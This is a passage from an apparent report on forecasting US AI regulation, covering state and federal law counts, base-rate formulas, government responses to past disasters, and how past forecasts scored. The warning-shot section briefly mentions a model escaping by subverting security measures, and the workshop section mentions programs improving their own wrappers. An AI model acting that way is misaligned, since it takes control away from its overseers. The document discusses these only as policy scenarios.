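State legislatures enact a larger share of their AI bills than Congress enacts of all its bills, but very few of those state laws bind frontier developers.

| Year | AI bills introduced | AI laws enacted | Frontier safety laws enacted | Frontier safety bills vetoed |
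|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | 49 | None | None known |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | None | California's SB 1047 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | None known |
| 2026 | Over 1,500 | 109 by 1 July | Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | None known |

MultiState counted the bills introduced from 2023 to 2025 and the laws enacted in 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI counted the 49 laws enacted in 2023. For 2026, Engine counted the bills introduced and Brennen counted the laws. Because they define an AI law differently, only the 2024 and 2025 figures are fairly comparable. The share of bills enacted fell from 16% to 12% between those years.

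That rate is about normal for a state legislature. Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) finds that New York's governor signed 11% of all bills from the 2023–24 session. About half of New York's bills have a sponsor in only one house and so can't become law. Excluding those bills, the rate is 22%.

The table gives vetoes only for frontier safety bills, because a yearly total for all AI bills would have to come from trackers that list bills one by one. Governors have vetoed other AI bills too. Steptoe lists a veto of California's LEAD for Kids Act, and Brennen mentions one of a Maine moratorium on data centres. Of the four frontier safety bills known to have reached a governor, three became law, and the fourth was vetoed but led to SB 53 a year later. Connecticut also protected whistleblowers at frontier developers in 2026 but left out the risk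 assessments, incident reports and audits.

A law can also be enacted years before any of its duties apply. According to Engine, the audits that Illinois requires begin in 2028, which leaves time for a later legislature to change its mind, as Colorado's did about its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Executive orders and agency rules

A president can revoke any of a predecessor's orders, but most presidents revoke them selectively. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order of October 2023. Biden had signed 162 executive orders, so Trump revoked fewer than half of them that day, even if all 78 were executive orders.

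Orders on subjects that divide the parties are much less likely to last. In Richards's example, the rule on notices to workers about union membership changed each time the presidency changed party from 1993 to 2009. On AI, Biden kept Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020, which promoted American AI and set principles for the government's own use of it. Trump revoked Biden's order, which put duties on developers. Three orders are a very small sample, but they suggest that an order binding frontier developers is much more likely than average to be revoked when the other party takes the White House.

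Executive orders usually set deadlines for agencies, and estimates of how often agencies comply depend on who is checking. The Biden White House said in October 2024 that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due in the first year of its AI order. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked 45 requirements from Trump's two AI orders and a 2020 statute against public evidence and could verify fewer than 40% as implemented. The true rate was probably higher, because some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, but a forecasting question that requires public proof would still have resolved "no" in those cases.

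Federal rulemaking is slow. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, revises the text and then publishes a final rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under Biden's AI order on regular reporting by frontier developers. The order was then eleven months old, and the department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later.

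Agencies can move faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comments on it. Commerce did this in January 2025 with its export controls on AI chips and model weights. An agency may not need a new rule, as the letter to Anthropic shows.

Congress can also overturn a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority. Hay and Perez (2025), in *Number of CRA bills by stage in the legislative process, 1996−2024*, count 461 such resolutions. Both chambers passed 37, of which 20 became law and 17 were vetoed. Only about 4% of the resolutions succeeded, even though a filibuster can't block them, because a President who supports the rule can veto them.

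### Turning a record into a probability

Suppose an event happens at a constant average rate of r times a year. The chance of at least one event in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

The formula comes from dividing the period into m short intervals. The chance of no event in each interval is about 1 − rt/m, so the chance of no event in the whole period is about (1 − rt/m)^m, which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals shrink. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one event.

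States passed three frontier safety laws in the four years from 2023 to 2026, so the yearly rate, r, is 0.75. The chance of at least one more in the next year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. Over two years it is 78%. Multiplying the rate by two would give an impossible 150%.

Government actions often don't occur at a constant rate. Revocations of executive orders cluster in the first weeks of a new presidency, and federal laws cluster at the end of a Congress. Assuming a constant rate also overstates the chance that an agency will finish a rule quickly. An average of four years implies a rate of 0.25 per year, or a 22% chance that a new rule is finished within a year, but the fastest of the 16 rules took about a year. For rules, it is better to base a forecast on the stage the agency has reached.

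The formula is no use when the event has never happened, since the estimated rate is then zero. Congress had passed no safety statute for frontier developers by the end of 2025, but nobody should have concluded that it never would. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, deals with this case. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that before any evidence every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n years, the chance of success in the next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no successes, this becomes

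P = 1/(n + 2)

Counting from 2023 gives three years without a statute by the end of 2025, so the chance of one in 2026 is 1/5, or 20%. Counting from 2016 gives ten such years and a chance of 1/12, or 8%. If 2026 also ends without a statute, the chances for 2027 fall to 17% and just under 8%.

Forecasters can combine the two formulas for deadlines that don't fall at the end of a year. A yearly chance of 20% corresponds to a constant rate of −ln(0.8), or 0.22 per year, which gives a chance of 28% over eighteen months. The 8% estimate gives 12% over the same period.

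With so few years of data, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a new federal statute a 50% chance in its first year, which is high for Congress. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1. After n years without a statute, it gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) for the next year, which is 12.5% counting from 2023 and 4.5% counting from 2016.

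### Which past cases to count

The 8% and 20% estimates differ only in when they start counting. Neither count includes a success, so the record can't be used to tell which estimate is better. To choose between them, a forecaster has to judge in which years Congress could realistically have passed such a law.

The argument for starting in 2023 is that hardly anyone in Congress was proposing rules for frontier developers before then. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and years without such proposals are weak evidence of how Congress treats them. The best reason for starting in 2016 seems to be that Stanford HAI's series begins that year. By this argument, 2023 is clearly the better start, though it leaves only three trials.

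Someone more doubtful about Congress could see AI as just the latest technology it has failed to regulate. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a general online privacy law in 2000, and Congress had not passed one by the end of 2025. Treating those 26 years as failed trials gives a chance of 1/28, or under 4%, for the next year. The comparison is somewhat useful because privacy bills also faced industry opposition and disputes over preemption. But privacy concerns have never led the government to order a leading company's newest product offline. Someone who expects a serious AI accident would instead look at how often disasters in other industries led to new laws, which may be a much higher rate.

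Forecasters would be wrong to pick one of these numbers because it matches a forecast they already have in mind. It is safer to write down two or three plausible reference classes before calculating anything, and to report the range if their rates differ. Averaging the rates is also defensible, but the weights should reflect how closely each class resembles the case.

### Many bills on one subject

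The per-bill rate answers a narrower question than most forecasts ask. If n bills on a subject each have a chance p of passing, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The states show how large the difference can be. In 2025 the average state AI bill had a 12% chance of becoming law. There were about 24 such bills per state, so the formula gives a typical state a 95% chance of enacting at least one. Brennen reports that 46 of the 50 states did, or 92%. (His count of AI laws is not MultiState's, so the close match is partly luck.)

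The formula works much less well for federal rules on frontier developers, because the bills are not independent. Many are versions of the same proposal, and all of them face the same filibuster and the same President. For forty bills, each with a 2.5% chance of passing, the formula gives a 64% chance that at least one passes. If all forty passed or failed together, the chance would be 2.5%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and probably closer to 2.5% while the President opposes binding rules. If he changed his mind, the chances of all forty would rise at once.

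## How governments responded to disasters in other industries

After five of the best-known disasters since 1961, from the drug thalidomide to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress took a median of 17 months to pass a law. It passed no comparable law after the Equifax data breach or the East Palestine train derailment. A forecaster who expects a serious AI accident therefore has to estimate both how quickly and how often disasters lead to laws. The frequency is much harder to estimate. Political scientists have three main theories of why governments make rules in bursts, and each implies a different indicator to watch.

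### Three theories of sudden rule-making

John Kingdon introduced the policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent streams of activity. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes them as the recognition that something needs government action (the problem stream), the development of proposals (the policy stream), and elections, lobbying and the public mood (the politics stream). A policy window is a brief chance to join the three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that "policy entrepreneurs" help to join them. They spend time and money promoting a change, and present their preferred solution as the answer to whatever problem is getting attention.

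According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a policy window can close when the crisis ends, key personnel change or there is no agreed proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them. On this theory, a law passes fairly soon or not at all, and it closely resembles an existing draft.

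The thalidomide disaster helped pass a drug bill that was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices in 1959 and introduced the bill in 1961, but by mid-1962 a committee had removed much of its content. Then the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad. Congress passed a strengthened bill within three months of the report. Its best-known provision required companies to prove that new drugs work, which had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative but unsafe, and the FDA had been reviewing new drugs for safety since 1938.

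Kingdon's theory is hard to test, because once a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a policy window that preceded it. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply the theory, and they acknowledge complaints that such work lacks rigour and that researchers define the same terms differently. Kingdon designed the theory to explain which subjects get onto the agenda, and other researchers later extended it to final decisions.

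Thomas Birkland calls a disaster a focusing event if it is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and if the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and covers failures as well as successes. His work predicts an immediate jump in attention, but whether a law follows depends on who is organized in that field and what they want. The evidence is therefore stronger that disasters lead to hearings and debate than that they lead to statutes.

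Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology for their theory that policy barely moves for long periods and then moves a great deal. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) trace this to attention. A government can deal with only a few problems at once, so it neglects most of them and then overreacts to the ones it notices. If policy instead moved by regular small adjustments, they argue, the changes would follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Researchers compare the two shapes with a statistic called kurtosis:

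k = average of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − x̄)²)²

Here xᵢ is one change, such as the yearly percentage change in a budget, and x̄ is the average change. Suppose that over 100 years a budget rises by 10% in one year, falls by 10% in another and stays flat in the rest. The top of the fraction is 200 and the bottom is 2², so k is 50, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The two big changes dominate the result because the formula uses fourth powers.

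Actual budgets have this general shape. *Explaining Punctuations* plots changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2009 and finds many tiny changes, a surprising number of huge ones and few medium-sized ones. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares government activities in the United States, Belgium and Denmark over several decades. In each country, kurtosis was higher for institutions where decisions took more effort, and it rose from the early stages of policymaking, such as monitoring problems, to final outputs such as budgets.

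Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, asks how much we can learn from the shape of such a distribution. Fat tails could just mean that problems arrive in large shocks. Baumgartner and colleagues reasonably answer that institutions in the same country face the same problems, so differences in kurtosis between them must come from the institutions.

They compare policy change to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates in place until the pressure is too great. The size of the earthquake depends on how much pressure has built up, so even a large one needs no unusual push at the end. If laws work the same way, a fairly minor incident could set off a major statute after years of failed bills, while a much worse one could produce nothing if it came before pressure had built up. The theory doesn't predict when a law will pass, but it suggests that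 hearings should respond to events more smoothly than statutes do. This is another reason not to read a burst of hearings as a sign that a law is close.

### How long five laws took

The table counts from the day the disaster began or became public to the day the President signed the law.

| Disaster | Start date | Federal law | Signed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's bankruptcy | 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 30 July 2002 | 8 |
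| Thalidomide withdrawn in West Germany | 26 November 1961 | Kefauver-Harris drug amendments | 10 October 1962 | 10 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill | 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 18 August 1990 | 17 |
| Financial crisis (Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy) | 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 21 July 2010 | 22 |
| First Boeing 737 MAX crash | 29 October 2018 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | 27 December 2020 | 26 |

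The median lag is 17 months. Two of the start dates are debatable. Counting from the Washington Post's story of July 1962 shortens the thalidomide lag to three months, and counting from the second crash shortens the 737 MAX lag to 22 months, but the median stays at 17 either way.

Seventeen months is a long time, since the opportunity to legislate after a disaster is supposed to pass quickly. In some cases a second shock kept attention on the subject. The Senate had not yet voted on its accounting bill when the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge fraud on 25 June 2002, and the President signed the final law 35 days later. The aviation law passed as part of a year-end spending bill.

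Agencies can act much faster under powers they already have. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, but Congress took another 21 months to change how the agency certifies aircraft. On the oversight scale, the grounding would count as a peak of 5, reached within days.

### What a list of famous laws leaves out

People remember these five disasters partly because a law followed each one. No comparable federal law followed any of the next four within 26 months, the longest lag in the first table.

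| Disaster | Date | Deaths | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion | 20 April 2010 | 11 | New drilling rules from the Interior Department; a House bill died in the Senate |
| Fertilizer explosion in West, Texas | 17 April 2013 | 15 | An executive order, then a chemical safety rule in 2017, mostly rescinded in 2019 |
| Equifax data breach | Disclosed 7 September 2017 | None | A settlement with regulators and free credit freezes |
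| East Palestine derailment | 3 February 2023 | None | A rail safety bill cleared a Senate committee and lapsed |

Deciding what counts as "comparable" takes some judgement. Eight months after Equifax disclosed the breach, Congress passed a law that made credit freezes free, and someone classifying cases generously could count that as a response. But the law did not require companies like Equifax to protect their data better, and most of it loosened the bank rules in Dodd-Frank.

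Five of the nine disasters led to a law, or 56%. That is not a base rate, because the choice of cases fixed the answer in advance. To see how large the distortion can be, let r be the true share of disasters that lead to a law, a the share of those that people remember, and b the share of the others that people remember. The rate among remembered disasters is then

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose that only 10% of serious disasters lead to a law, and that people remember 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The formula gives 50%. (The inputs are invented, since nobody has a complete list of disasters to measure them from.)

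Leaving out the failures also makes governments look faster than they were. The 17-month median covers only the disasters that led to a law. If the four that did not are counted as taking more than 26 months, the median for all nine is 26 months. With two more failures there would be no median, because fewer than half of the cases would have led to a law within the period.

Studies that start with disasters and then count any laws that followed avoid this problem, but they are rare. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress on 22 disaster-reduction activities from 1 to 5. It compared the change in each country's average rating between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of natural disasters in the first period, measured against that country's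 long-term average.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did no better than the rest, and if anything slightly worse. The result held after the researchers adjusted for income, starting scores and type of disaster. Individual countries varied widely. Chile and Japan are both rich and suffered far worse disasters than usual, but Chile's average rating rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.

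This study is much better evidence than a list of famous laws, but it isn't a close match for AI. It uses governments' ratings of their own preparation for floods and storms, where there is usually no company to blame and no industry to regulate. According to the study, earlier research relied mostly on one or a few cases and found that some disasters changed policy while others reinforced existing policy.

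### What separated the two groups

The number of people a disaster kills is a poor guide to whether a new law will follow. Laws followed the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, and thalidomide, which harmed thousands of babies. But the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed damage to a coastline, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed losses to people's savings. The explosions in the Gulf of Mexico and in Texas killed 26 people in total and led to no safety statute.

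Congress is probably more likely to pass a law after a disaster if a bill is already in circulation. Senator Kefauver had a drug bill before the thalidomide scandal, and Congress had been arguing about oil spill liability since the 1970s when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. But data security bills had been around for more than a decade when Equifax disclosed its breach, and they still didn't pass. Sponsors introduced the rail safety bill within a month of the East Palestine derailment, which suggests that Congress seldom fails to act because it lacks a drafted bill.

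All nine industries had at least one federal regulator with some authority, so these cases can't show whether an existing regulator makes a statute more likely. A regulator allows a faster response, as with the grounding of the 737 MAX, and this could reduce the pressure for a law. Frontier AI has no dedicated federal regulator, so its comparison with these industries is weakest on this point.

Congress can regulate an industry without its consent. Much of the accounting profession opposed Sarbanes-Oxley and the big banks fought Dodd-Frank, but both became law. Dodd-Frank passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39, when Democrats held nearly enough seats to end a filibuster on their own. The House passed its offshore drilling bill in July 2010, three months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but the Senate never voted on it. Industry opposition probably matters most when a bill has fewer than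 60 supporters in the Senate, which is nearly always the case.

These patterns were found with hindsight in nine hand-picked cases, and with four possible causes it is easy to find an explanation that fits. The 60-vote threshold is the most convincing part because it has a known mechanism. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields, which is another reason for caution.

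### Would an AI warning shot lead to regulation?

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk have argued for years about "warning shots", meaning incidents serious enough to reveal a danger but limited enough to leave time to respond. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term more narrowly as a "non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

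The best-known sceptical case is *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares 2022), which argues from COVID-19. Nate Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, should be comparatively easy because a pandemic had just killed millions, the research often depended on public money, and few people had a stake in it. AI, by contrast, has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. He wrote that by October 2022 the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

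Soares also considered the reply that AI might need only small interventions from government, which he said he didn't really understand. Another reply was that the campaigners were young and would have more senior allies by the time it mattered. He had some sympathy with this but doubted that sensible advisers have much effect. He concluded that anyone counting on governments to start taking the danger seriously has to explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

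Many of the replies appeared on the forum LessWrong, where he posted as So8res (2022). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and that COVID-19 is a single example. Others looked for successes and named the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kaj Sotala recalled that a researcher had summarised such cases by saying things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". This supports So8res's argument, since many people want AI. The commenter Mau countered that nuclear weapons spread slowly even though many states wanted them. LawrenceC replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and had the power to pressure smaller countries.

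The argument is also weak because Soares was judging the campaign less than two years after he had recommended it. One commenter on his post said that activists outside effective altruism normally allow six to ten years for major legislation, citing an eight-year, $100 million campaign that contributed to the law letting Medicare negotiate drug prices. Another commenter mentioned that Congress had dropped $30 billion in funding for pandemic preparedness, partly because few voters were asking for it.

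The record on gain-of-function research is also less bleak than it looked in 2022. According to Evans and Muldoon (2021), US policy in 2011 covered only influenza. After a series of laboratory safety scares in 2014, the Obama administration paused funding that October for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China, and a pause on it at home until a new policy was ready. The 2014 scares killed nobody but led to restrictions within months, while the response to a pandemic took five years and a change of President. Neither action was the worldwide ban Soares had in mind, but "approximately nothing" is no longer accurate. The contrast also supports Kingdon, because an election seems to have mattered more than the number of deaths.

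Several researchers thought he should have focused on AI companies rather than governments. On LessWrong, evhub hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of companies already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and Rohin Shah made much the same point. Thomas Larsen agreed with the sceptical view of governments but expected OpenAI to move most of its resources into safety work, which another commenter, habryka, offered to bet against. Even if Larsen were right, voluntary changes inside a company would not change the level of government oversight.

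A government might also respond by speeding up development. The commenter quanticle argued that officials who see AI as a contest with China could accept more risk to stay ahead. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik is a good precedent. *Warning shots* uses it to show that institutions react more to shocks than to forecasts, and notes that the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. That money went into catching up with the Soviet Union, so someone counting only new restrictions would have missed this response.

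People may not agree that a warning shot has happened. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" in response to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern's reasoning was that nothing terrible has happened yet and a sceptic can dismiss the event as a bug that the company will soon fix. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says an event would be harder to dismiss if it were timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. These conditions resemble those of Birkland's focusing events, and an oil spill meets them far more easily than a model that misbehaves in a test. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that a model clearly caught subverting security measures to escape would be convincing, but that milder versions could look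 harmless.

Much of the disagreement is about how large a government response must be to count. Soares doubted that governments would coordinate well enough to prevent a catastrophe. Most forecasting questions are about something far smaller, such as one federal statute that requires an outside audit. Soares and a forecaster who expects such a statute could both be right.

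## 2023 and 2024: the first rules and the first forecasts

In spring 2023, a group of forecasters and AI experts gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. The Commerce Department was demanding such reports by January 2024. Forecasters in this period did best where a government had announced what it would do and when. They had more trouble with decisions that depended on one person, such as President Biden's executive order and Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047.

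### What the federal government did

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and test models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts. Eight more companies joined in September. Nobody could fine a company for breaking these promises, so the commitments are at level 1 on the oversight scale.

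Biden's order of 30 October 2023 took the federal government to level 2. Manifold's *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2 of the Biden*, a question on a site where people mostly bet play money, quotes section 4.2. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require regular reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a very capable general model that could threaten security. The reports had to include how companies protected training against sophisticated attackers. The order's threshold of 10^26 computing operations was probably more than any developer had used on a public model by then. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. The 90 days ran out on 28 January 2024, and Commerce met the deadline or only just missed it.

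Manifold's *Will the AI compute/training reporting requirements in §4.2 of the 10/30 AI*, a market on whether anyone would challenge the reporting duty in court, resolved "no", though some people had expected the courts to become involved. It had only three traders. Trump instead repealed the order early in his second term, as the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). In Manifold's *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, traders gave the reporting duty a 12% chance of surviving to the end of 2025 if he won.

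The reporting duty also led to a forecasting question that nobody could score. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would conclude before 2026 that a model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 31 forecasters put the probability at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question. Companies reported to Commerce in confidence, so outsiders might never have learned the answer.

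The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, on 1 November 2023, two days after the order. The institute could test models and write guidance but could not require a developer to hand over a model, so its founding alone doesn't change the oversight level. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release, which was another level 1 commitment. At the end of 2024 the federal standing level was 2, based entirely on an order that the next President had promised to revoke.

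### The workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute

In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute ran a two-day workshop with Metaculus to find out which policies would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The institute is the nonprofit behind the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. About 20 professional forecasters and experts in AI or policy took part in the workshop.

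The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause to human extinction. The experts suggested which developments could lead to each one, and mixed teams then forecast the developments and possible policies. According to Metaculus, five or six people answered each question on average, and the published figures are medians. With so few answers, a median could move by several points if one participant changed their mind. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had only "low to moderate resilience".

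| Forecast | Probability | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Happened in January 2024 |
| Limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | None |
| Restrictions to stop models from calling themselves, by 2027 | 7% | None |
| Those restrictions plus a ban on open-sourcing powerful models, by 2027 | 5% | None |
| Compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used, by 2028 | 7% | Open |
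| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Open |
| Public stance against AI racing by 2025: US President | 8.5% | No clear case |
| The same: China's President | 5% | No clear case |
| The same: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | About 25% each | No clear case |
| Joint statement by three of the largest labs committing to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Disputable |
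| Both candidates discuss AI meaningfully in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | Did not happen |
| An open-source equal of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Happened in 2024 |
| A moderate AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% | Disputable |
| AI kills more than 10% of people by 2030 | 2% | Open |

The reporting forecast was the least accurate policy forecast, with a Brier score of 0.72. The participants may have been thinking mainly of Congress, which has still not passed such a law. Biden's order instead used the Defense Production Act. The question would have resolved "no" if it had required the duty to be in force at the deadline, because Trump had revoked the order by then. Forecasts of the peak level and the standing level would therefore have needed different probabilities.

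Metaculus summed up the workshop as finding a low likelihood of "meaningful" US policy action before 2027, which it defined as action that reduces existential risk by a non-trivial amount. The conclusion may still be right, since it is doubtful that a year of confidential reports reduced that risk by much.

The participants were most optimistic about restrictions on APIs, the channels through which other software sends requests to a model. Programs such as Auto-GPT, which had just appeared, wrapped a language model in code that let it set its own tasks and call itself repeatedly. The participants worried that such a program might improve its own wrapper, and they put the chance of this at 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them. Adding a government ban on open-sourcing powerful models lowered the figure to 60%. No government has tried either policy in this form, so nobody can check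 the 67% and 60% against events. Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted access to two models, but it was meant to deny foreigners access and didn't stop a model from calling itself.

Some found limits on computing capacity less attractive because others might catch up if the leading companies could not pull ahead by using more computing power. Participants put the chance of more than ten leading developers in 2030 at 51% without limits and 68% with them. The group that studied this still thought the benefit of slower progress would outweigh the harm of a more crowded race.

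Whether the labs have made the joint statement is open to interpretation. Most of the largest labs made the July 2023 commitments within a few months of the workshop, and the White House accord of September 2026 has six signatories. A strict judge would count neither, because both are promises to test and check models, not to limit how capable they may become.

### The forecast with and without a warning shot

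Participants repeatedly said that a warning shot could win support for policies that were politically impossible at the time. In estimates published by Metaculus, they gave a 30% chance that the US would limit computing for training runs by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance if it did not.

A moderate catastrophe meant a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. The definition set a low bar for the official reaction and required no minimum amount of damage.

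The figures can be checked against each other. If q is the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2025, the overall chance of limits by then is

P = 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.2q

The participants gave a moderate catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030. If the risk was the same every year, q is about 33% by the start of 2025 and P is about 17%. But they gave limits on computing capacity only a 15% chance by 2027. The chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. This small gap could come from different people answering the two questions, from slightly different definitions of a limit, or from a belief that most of the risk lay late in the decade.

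No limits came before the deadline of 1 January 2025, and Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, which had the same deadline, resolved "no". No incident in 2023 or 2024 clearly met the definition of a moderate catastrophe either, although someone who counts any harm that alarmed a minister could disagree. On the usual reading, the 30% forecast is void because its condition was not met, so only the 10% forecast can be scored, and it did well. The incidents of 2026 are much stronger candidates for a warning shot, but they came after the deadline, so the participants' question did not test their main idea about how governments change their minds.

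### Metaculus's 2023 questions on regulation

Metaculus' *Regulation of AI* (2023) is a series of 42 questions, most of them about tools the US government could use in the near term. Many of the important questions had a deadline at the end of 2025.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman called in Washington for the government to license the training of large models. The next day, Metaculus opened the question *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023). Forecasters there put the probability at 10% in October 2024, just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and traders on a Manifold market with the same title put it at 21% at one point. Neither the US nor California introduced a licence. The Metaculus forecast had fallen to 0.1% by November 2025, but this shows no skill because the question had only a few weeks left.

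Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, with 43 forecasters, also resolved "no". Traders on Manifold's market of the same name still gave it 1.5% about two weeks before the deadline. A third proposal would have required buyers of large numbers of GPUs, the chips used to train models, to report how they used them. In Metaculus' *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report*, 34 forecasters put this at about 21% in December 2024, and no such general requirement is known to have followed. The reporting rule for computing clusters in Biden's order had already come fairly close to one.

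Export controls were the exception. In January 2025, 74 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* gave a 75% chance of controls before 2026. Some of them may already have known about the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which came out that month. The framework's threshold for controls on models was 10^26 operations, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework but had not formally done so by late October, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls*. As the Metaculus question is worded, the answer is therefore probably "yes", although the government never enforced the rule.

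The forecast on access to models looks better now than it did at its deadline. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?* grouped possible restrictions by how many foreigners the government would shut out. In January 2025, its 19 forecasters gave 35% to a ban on some named entities and 7% to a ban on all non-US users with exceptions by licence. No such restriction is known from 2025, but five and a half months after the deadline, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic that closely resembles the 7% option.

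Questions about announced plans were easier. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) concerned a law already in its final negotiations, and forecasters had reached 99% by the time it resolved "yes" in July 2024. Trump's promise to revoke Biden's order also helped forecasters. An announced date is evidence that someone in power is working on the matter, but it doesn't guarantee that they will finish. Commerce, for example, never finished its rule on regular reporting. In spring 2023 no official had announced anything like section 4.2, which may explain why the workshop missed it.

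### SB 1047

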